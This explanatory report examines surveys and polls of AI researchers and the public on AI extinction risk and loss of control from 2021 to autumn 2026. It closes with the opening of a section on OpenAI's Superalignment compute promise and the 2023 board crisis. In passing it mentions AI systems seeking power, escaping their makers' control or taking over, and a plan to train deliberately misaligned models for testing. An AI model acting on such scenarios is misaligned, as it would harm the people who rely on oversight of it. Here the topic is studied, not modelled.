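One possible reason is that the 2023 survey invited researchers from six venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. These respondents' opinions were very similar to everyone else's, so the wider invitation list probably explains little.

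People who gave up partway are a bigger problem. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the question about outcomes, but in 2022 only 76% did, probably because more than a quarter of respondents never finished the survey. Nobody knows how the 179 people missing from the 2022 figure would have answered. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That is an extreme assumption, but if they had been half as likely as the others to give at least 10%, the share would have been 42%, and the fall would shrink to about 4 points. If they were unusually worried, the real fall was larger than it looks.

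Even a real fall would not show how ChatGPT affected researchers' views. The team did not survey the same people both times, so some of the difference may come from new people entering the field rather than from anyone changing their mind. The months between the surveys also brought GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement, Hinton's resignation and a surge of government activity. ChatGPT helped to cause some of these events, but they could have moved opinion in different directions. Using a flawed chatbot every day might have reassured some researchers, while others might have reacted against headlines about extinction. Nearly every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT by October 2023, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

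The surveys do suggest that ChatGPT did not make researchers in general much more pessimistic, though it had that effect on a few famous ones. Such a change should have shown up in the 2023 answers, and biases in the surveys could have hidden it only by more than cancelling it out. The surveys can't show what caused the earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence, but such an abrupt break from the previous six years suggests that something in the fourteen months between the last two surveys was responsible. Rapid progress in language models is the obvious candidate, and ChatGPT was the most visible part of it.

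### The question about losing control

AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, and a second asked the same with a limit of 100 years. A third asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause it. The third comes closest to measuring fear of losing control, and its median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The median answer to the first was 5% in both years.

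These answers are hard to reconcile. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. But different people answered each version, and the difference may be smaller than the medians suggest. In 2023, 51% of those who read the version about control gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who read the general version. That four-point gap could be chance, but it doubled the median because one share was just above half and the other just below. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

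The steady 10% is weak evidence that fear of losing control stayed the same after ChatGPT. Only 162 people answered that version of the question in 2022, and 661 in 2023. With those sample sizes, chance alone could have moved the measured share giving at least 10% by 8 or 9 points in either direction, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change.

In 2023 the team also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Hinton's argument depends on AI systems seeking control as a means to other goals, which most respondents thought unlikely by 2043. They could still consistently give catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance, because that only requires thinking such behaviour is possible.

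When respondents rated 11 scenarios, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. Two other scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals. Ranked by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh, and such systems becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. More than 30% of respondents still thought each of these deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a rating doesn't show whether someone thinks a danger is likely or only that it would be terrible.

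### Are the questions biased?

When AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several people invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected to being told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He also suspected that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey did not specify how AI was supposed to kill everyone, and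 that such vague speculation drew attention away from urgent problems.

Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organizations linked to the effective altruism movement. Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher who had criticized the pause letter's wording, pointed out that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people would do the same.

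Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She answers other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. In 2023 about 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust. Only 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and people who had given it little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%, so the headline figure did not depend on enthusiasts. She had spent much of the funding on paying respondents to reduce bias, and thought it would be odd to then introduce bias to please the funders.

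This is a good defence against the charge that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond, but those who did answered much as junior researchers did. Dietterich's complaint about having to assume high-level machine intelligence applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the direct questions about extinction, which mention only "future AI advances". The median for the general version of the extinction question was also 5%. Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer. Grace herself says that it is not entirely clear what respondents had in mind, and that the "similarly permanent" wording covers outcomes other than extinction, as some respondents also wrote. A headline about wiping out humanity omits those other outcomes.

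The criticism matters less for comparing 2022 with 2023. If leading questions raise the answers by about the same amount each time, they make both years' figures too high but have little effect on the difference between them.

### What researchers name unprompted

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a group at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The group tried to avoid suggesting any danger by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They thought that asking for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treated researchers as prophets and concealed how varied and unsure their opinions were. They invited 99,516 people whose names appeared on papers from a popular preprint site, where researchers post work before journals accept it, and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses,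 of which 3,718 answered the open question.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, sorted most of these answers by hand after an attempt to automate the work proved unhelpful. The final scheme had 51 categories, and each answer could belong to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, and O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks".

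That headline depends on how the team defined its categories. Worries about "alignment and control" had a separate category, which was slightly larger. So did disempowerment, meaning a loss of human agency, and "advanced AI", which covered superintelligent or sentient systems. The next table adds these categories together. The totals are upper limits on the true shares, because an answer that fell into two categories is counted twice.

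| Categories included | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Existential risk, alignment and control | 7.4% |
| Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment | 8.4% |
| Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI | 10.4% |
| All of these and lack of human oversight | 12.3% |

Worry about control, grouped as broadly as possible, could be more common than any single category in the original list. It would still be much less common than concerns about how people use AI if those categories were also combined. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

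The 8.4% grouping seems the fairest measure of concern about loss of control. Answers about existential risk included "Rogue AI taking over", and disempowerment fits a gradual loss of control in which people hand over decisions. "Advanced AI" is more doubtful, since the respondent whom the team quotes said only that AGI is "the most interesting one". About one researcher in 12 would therefore seem to have named something close to loss of control as their main worry, which is more than twice the headline figure of 3% but still a small minority. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because more people mentioned control or alignment.

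The question allowed only one main worry, so the other researchers may have been concerned too, and the result does not contradict AI Impacts' figures. Still, the London respondents were fairly optimistic overall, with 87% thinking AI's benefits at least balanced its risks and only 9% thinking the risks were greater.

Nobody asked a similar group this question before November 2022, so the survey cannot show whether ChatGPT made researchers more or less likely to think of loss of control unprompted. If hardly anyone would have named it in 2021, 8% after the release could be a large increase.

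### Two ways to count a response rate

Grace has criticized the London survey in turn. She writes that it had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers, made no reported effort to reduce or measure the bias caused by people not replying, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. O'Donovan and colleagues report the London survey's response rate as 7.6%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260 (4.3%). Grace's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end. Invited researchers were therefore between two and three times as likely to complete the AI Impacts survey as the London one.

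A low response rate distorts a survey's results mainly when the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts used public information to compare a sample of its respondents with people who had not responded. It found that women and people in industry were underrepresented among respondents, but it could not compare the two groups' opinions. The London team assumes some self-selection and warns against reading too much into its results. It also invited a wider range of people than AI Impacts did, including scientists who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. Someone who uses AI to analyse medical scans may have little reason to think about superintelligence, so the two surveys would probably have produced different results even if everyone had replied.

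### Does working closer to AI make people more worried?

In both surveys, respondents in industry were about as concerned about existential risk as those in universities. If companies were hiding the danger, one might expect their employees to be the most alarmed. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Industry respondents were more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and more of them agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both groups.

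In these surveys, "industry" includes far more than the frontier laboratories. A programmer who builds recommendation systems for a shop counts the same as someone who trains OpenAI's newest model. About 77% of the London respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and people in industry were much less likely than academics to answer the AI Impacts survey. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of opinion inside the frontier laboratories, whose behaviour matters most.

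O'Donovan and colleagues relate their results to the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociology of technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people closest to a technology tend to be less sure of it than those one step removed. The builders know about the compromises and the tests that nearly failed, while managers and investors mostly see the finished product. If this holds for AI, executives and commentators should make confident forecasts of paradise or extinction more often than researchers do.

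The idea is plausible, but the London survey is a weak test of it. The team took the variety of worries researchers named as a sign of uncertainty, but a group can disagree widely even if every member is certain. A proper test would also need answers from people one step removed from the research, such as executives. The survey mainly compared researchers with the British public, and on one question, about the data companies may use for training, 25% of the public but only 5% of researchers said they didn't know. AI Impacts' results offer slightly better support, since many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. However, Hinton and LeCun were about as close to the technology as anyone could be, and both had firm opinions.

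Other surveys suggest that researchers often have both hopes and fears about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize one by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, about twice the share among the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public, but also in favour of more regulation. In a survey with 475 respondents from Dietterich's association, 76% thought that simply scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This view is close to LeCun's and might explain why some researchers who accept the argument about control are in no hurry to act on it.

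### The effect of whom one asks

The highest estimates come from people who already work on the problem or choose to engage with it. In February 2026 the organizers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees, most of them prominent in AI safety or related work, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates also cover nuclear war and other causes, although several comments were about AI.

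That median is five times the one AI Impacts found. Safety leaders know the arguments better than most researchers do, but they also chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing. The organizers had invited people who were concerned about existential risk, so a low median would have been surprising. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about machines smarter than humans gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Thinking about the danger may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

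When the organizers asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. On balance, respondents slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over. They may have felt that this danger already received enough money and attention, since the question was about changing the current balance.

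People with no professional involvement in AI can give still higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the organizers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, and people who chose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not a typical group.

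Changing the definition of disaster has a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round exercise from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. These estimates are not directly comparable with the long-run figure of 5%, because a catastrophe in this exercise could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

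### What has happened since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had apparently not published the results by early December 2026. In its FAQ, written after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, Grace describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey to compare 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question with those of human researchers.

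*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, so opinion may have shifted since then. But researchers can want companies to slow the most advanced systems without preferring slower progress everywhere, and the new survey questioned a different group, who might have answered differently from AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 too. AI Impacts' 2024 results will not show whether opinion shifted, because they were collected before most of the events that might have changed researchers' minds.

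## Public opinion from before ChatGPT to autumn 2026

Americans grew much more worried about AI at some point between December 2022 and August 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 most of them wanted companies to slow down. It is harder to establish how many people fear losing control of AI. Few pollsters asked about that before ChatGPT, and in 2026 the share of Americans who seemed to fear for humanity's survival ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys capture only one moment, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The best evidence comes from the few pollsters who have repeated a question over several years.

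### Polls from before and after the release

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every result. In November 2021, in the last poll before ChatGPT, 37% were more concerned than excited. In the first poll after its release, about two weeks later, 38% were. The share had risen to 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

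The next table shows Pew's results alongside those of the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | – |
| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT released* | *ChatGPT released* |
| December 2022 | 38% | – |
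| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | – | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – |

The public was not alarmed within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, but most people may not have tried it by then. As with AI Impacts' surveys, too much else happened between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 polls to separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of hearing famous people warn about one. Question wording doesn't explain the jump in concern between those two polls, because it was the same in both. Pew's 2021 question opened by describing AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognizing speech, which may have made AI sound tamer.

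Over those eight months the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. The question measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times, so the flat results since then don't rule out growing fear. The words "in daily life" also direct attention to chatbots at work or in school rather than to extinction.

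Britain has better polling on extinction. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause gained over those 15 months, although nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead. YouGov published this result soon after the extinction statement, while the prime minister was assuring people that his government was looking at the risk.

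About one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no higher a share than a year earlier. They seem to have ranked AI higher among the possible causes without expecting extinction any sooner. The share who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI also rose, from 44% to 64%. It had been 27% in 2016, so support for such planning was growing well before ChatGPT's release.

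The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI that might have feelings, surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in 2023. Only nine of its 93 comparisons between the two years showed a statistically significant change, but Americans did feel more threatened by AI. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose gradually, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, with no obvious break after ChatGPT's release. Some people may want such a ban to protect the AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that in 2023, 63% also supported banning AI smarter than humans.

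These percentages are somewhat high because the institute leaves out people with no opinion. They also depend on where it finds its respondents. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same survey to a second sample of Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website that researchers use to find participants (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Only 57% of the Prolific group supported the ban on sentient AI, 9 points fewer than in the institute's sample from the same two months. That gap was bigger than the whole change since 2021. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these differences did not reliably explain the gap. A pollster who changed supplier between surveys could easily mistake the result for a shift in public opinion.

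### Fear that AI will end the human race

YouGov (2023) first asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end the human race on 3 April 2023, six days after the pause letter appeared, so the question has no result from before ChatGPT. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November with 1,989 adults, the combined share was 43%. A survey of 1,110 adults a year later found 36%, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. The share then rose again, to 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% the following spring (YouGov, 2026).

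With samples of about 1,100 people, chance can easily produce a 5-point difference between two polls. The 10-point fall by late 2024 and the later 9-point rise are too large to attribute to chance. But the spring 2026 figure is indistinguishable from the one three years earlier, even though AI had become far more capable in between. This may be because people's answers depend partly on what has been in the news, since the 2023 poll coincided with a burst of publicity about the danger.

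The question's position in the survey had also changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In 2026 it was the thirtieth, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. Half an hour of thinking about AI's dangers might make people more worried about extinction, or might make extinction seem remote by comparison.

People also express concern about extinction from AI more readily when a survey doesn't ask about other threats. Later in April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about AI and other possible causes of human extinction, and at least four of the others worried more people than AI did.

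While this series dipped and recovered, worry about more ordinary harms grew. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% six months later, and was 46% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share in its polls who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

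Pew found a similar but smaller rise in the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) discusses growing concern about AI alongside worry about job losses, and notes that young adults' concern has kept rising. A headline that half of Americans are "concerned about AI" may therefore mostly reflect worry about jobs.

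### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a resignation post by an Anthropic employee spread widely online, and warnings about AI agents escaping their makers' control were in the news. Several pollsters surveyed the public within a few weeks.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

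Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between misuse and loss of control, which pollsters seldom do. More people were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Only one in 12 AI researchers gave something close to loss of control as their main worry, a far smaller share than the public's 33%, but the researchers were answering an open question.

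The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (margin of error 2.9 points). Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers.

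Many Americans were already uneasy about the speed of AI before that September. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from January in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly. In late July, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 63% among 1,559 adult citizens. The pollsters used different methods, but their results give little reason to think that the alarm in September created the majority. Responses to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life also hardly changed, going from 55% in March to 53% in September.

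The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, was that most people who think AI is moving too fast don't want it to stop. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Stopping on that condition resembles the demand in the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, while slowing down is closer to the pause letter.

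### A party divide

In 2023 conservatives were at least as likely as liberals to fear that AI would end humanity, at 45% and 42% respectively, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was still 44% among conservatives.

This is hard to reconcile with YouGov's overall result in spring 2026, which was no higher than in April 2023. Either much of the change among liberals happened over the summer, or concern fell among moderates and people who don't identify with any ideology.

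Other polls that September found a similar divide. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,401 registered voters for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans in that poll called the risks of AI very serious. In the Associated Press poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast.

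President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and voters often take cues from their party's leaders. That could explain why Republicans' concern has not grown, but Democrats may equally be reacting against him or the technology companies. Even so, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told the Associated Press that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. They disagreed more about the environment and competing with other countries.

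### Why the percentages differ so much

Five questions asked in 2026 could all support a headline about Americans' fear of AI:

| Pollster and date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, March–April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
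| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Associated Press and NORC, September | Extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% |

The Argument, an online magazine, asked people what they expected, while YouGov and Quinnipiac asked how they felt. As with the researchers' ratings, people who answered "concerned" may have thought the outcome would be terrible without thinking it likely.

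The 28-point gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac has several possible causes. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points. Quinnipiac's wording was also much milder, and it is easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also asked after weeks of alarming news. Without a poll that put both questions to similar people at the same time, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the news.

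Concern may also be higher when a question names a specific cause. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that some technology will. Yet the share of people who were concerned was 4 points lower when YouGov asked about "a technology" in March 2026 than when it asked about AI a few weeks later. This difference could be due to chance, as could the similar one in AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

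Agreeing with a statement is easier still. In July 2023, YouGov read the extinction statement to 1,001 American voters for a think tank, the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study mentioned earlier, cites this poll and a 2024 poll in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

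In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, the lowest share for any of the 16 worries listed. The shares for the other 15 ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for deepfakes. "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" had the second-highest share, with 57% very concerned and another 23% somewhat concerned.

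This is close to a gradual loss of control. Together with the Associated Press result, it suggests that the public cares a lot about humans staying in charge, and much less about extinction, which surveys of experts tend to cover. But "human control" is vague. One respondent may picture a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, and another an insurance company that lets software reject claims. The people most worried about AI catastrophe can't assume that both support them.

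### High concern, low salience

Most of these polls name AI in the question, so they are little help in judging how important people consider it relative to other issues. Pollsters can measure that by asking people to name the country's most important problem.

AI enthusiasts and pessimists both tend to overestimate how many Americans will name computers or advancing technology as the top problem. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 did. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology by the end of the year was 2%, but the result was 0.625%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the forecasts. A few people had predicted more than 5% because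 they expected job losses and safety fears to draw public attention.

Salience had still increased, from around 0.4% in late 2024. But the same forecasters were roughly right about AI's scores on several technical tests and predicted only about half of the growth in AI companies' revenue, so they did not overestimate AI in general. They mistakenly expected other people to notice AI as much as they did, much as the most worried participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament overestimated everybody else's concern. Some people who were professionally concerned with AI risk avoided this mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the project's staff did particularly well on this question.

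In January 2026 the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans and found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue over the past year, though it still ranked only 29th out of 39.

In late May and early June, The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Jain (2026) calculates that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, and titles the result *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

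Jain's figures also suggest that many voters who ranked AI as a top issue were thinking about something other than extinction, such as jobs. If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, then about 2% did both. That means roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI highly expected extinction, not much more than the 27% among voters in general. Rounding makes this estimate very uncertain.

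It is probably too harsh to say that voters don't care. They had only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first whatever they think about superintelligence. Others may see no point in worrying. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A pollster could record him as worried about jobs, worried about survival or resigned, and each label would be partly right.

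The 0.6% and the 6% in 2026 are not directly comparable measures of salience, because the samples differed and choosing two issues gives AI more chances than naming a single biggest problem. The autumn polls also cannot show whether September's warnings made people think about AI more often, because the questions about survival, speed and control all mentioned it. AI became prominent in several election campaigns that autumn, but largely through local arguments over data centres, where people seldom complain that machines might take over.

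### An audience at Harvard

The small Harvard study tried to measure directly whether hearing the case for extinction risk changes people's minds. Polls taken months apart can't show this because too much else happens in between. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at the university for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

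Before and after the event, attendees used their phones to answer a version of AI Impacts' general extinction question that told them to assume AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose by only about 6 points, to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole 20-point range because it had been near the top of its previous range.

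People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 in this group, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, estimates rose by 3 points on average. Of the ten who described their knowledge as expert, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have already known the arguments or given more weight to Kestin's objections, but ten people are too few to tell. Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity with the subject.

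The result may explain how a minority view could spread quickly once it reached people who had never considered it. In the 2022 tournament, four months of debate barely changed the views of experts and superforecasters, whereas an hour changed the views of some of the newcomers at Harvard. But the Harvard audience had chosen to come, and 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. A random group of Americans might have been unmoved or left early.

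Some of the change may also have come from politeness or conformity, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unimpressed, the matched group makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, when the memory of a confident speaker would have faded.

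## Safety promises, the board crisis and resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly acknowledged that AI might escape human control, and made promises about it. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the problem, and Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had long since disbanded the team set up to use that computing power, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise.

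### OpenAI's 20% promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". ChatGPT's training had relied on human raters, but the company expected that people could not reliably judge the work of a system much more intelligent than themselves.

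OpenAI gave the team four years. The researchers planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To check whether they could trust such a system, they would use other AI systems to help people evaluate it and would search automatically for bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

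In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, but not as well as when they trained it on correct answers.

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means computing power, which mostly comes from specialized chips. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received close to that much. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

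The promise's loose wording makes it harder to say exactly how OpenAI broke it. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem rather than the team, and said it expected other teams to contribute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

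daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2%. This fits what Kahn's sources said, though a share of OpenAI's total computing power would not be directly comparable with a share of what it had in July 2023.

### Five days in November

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to put the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

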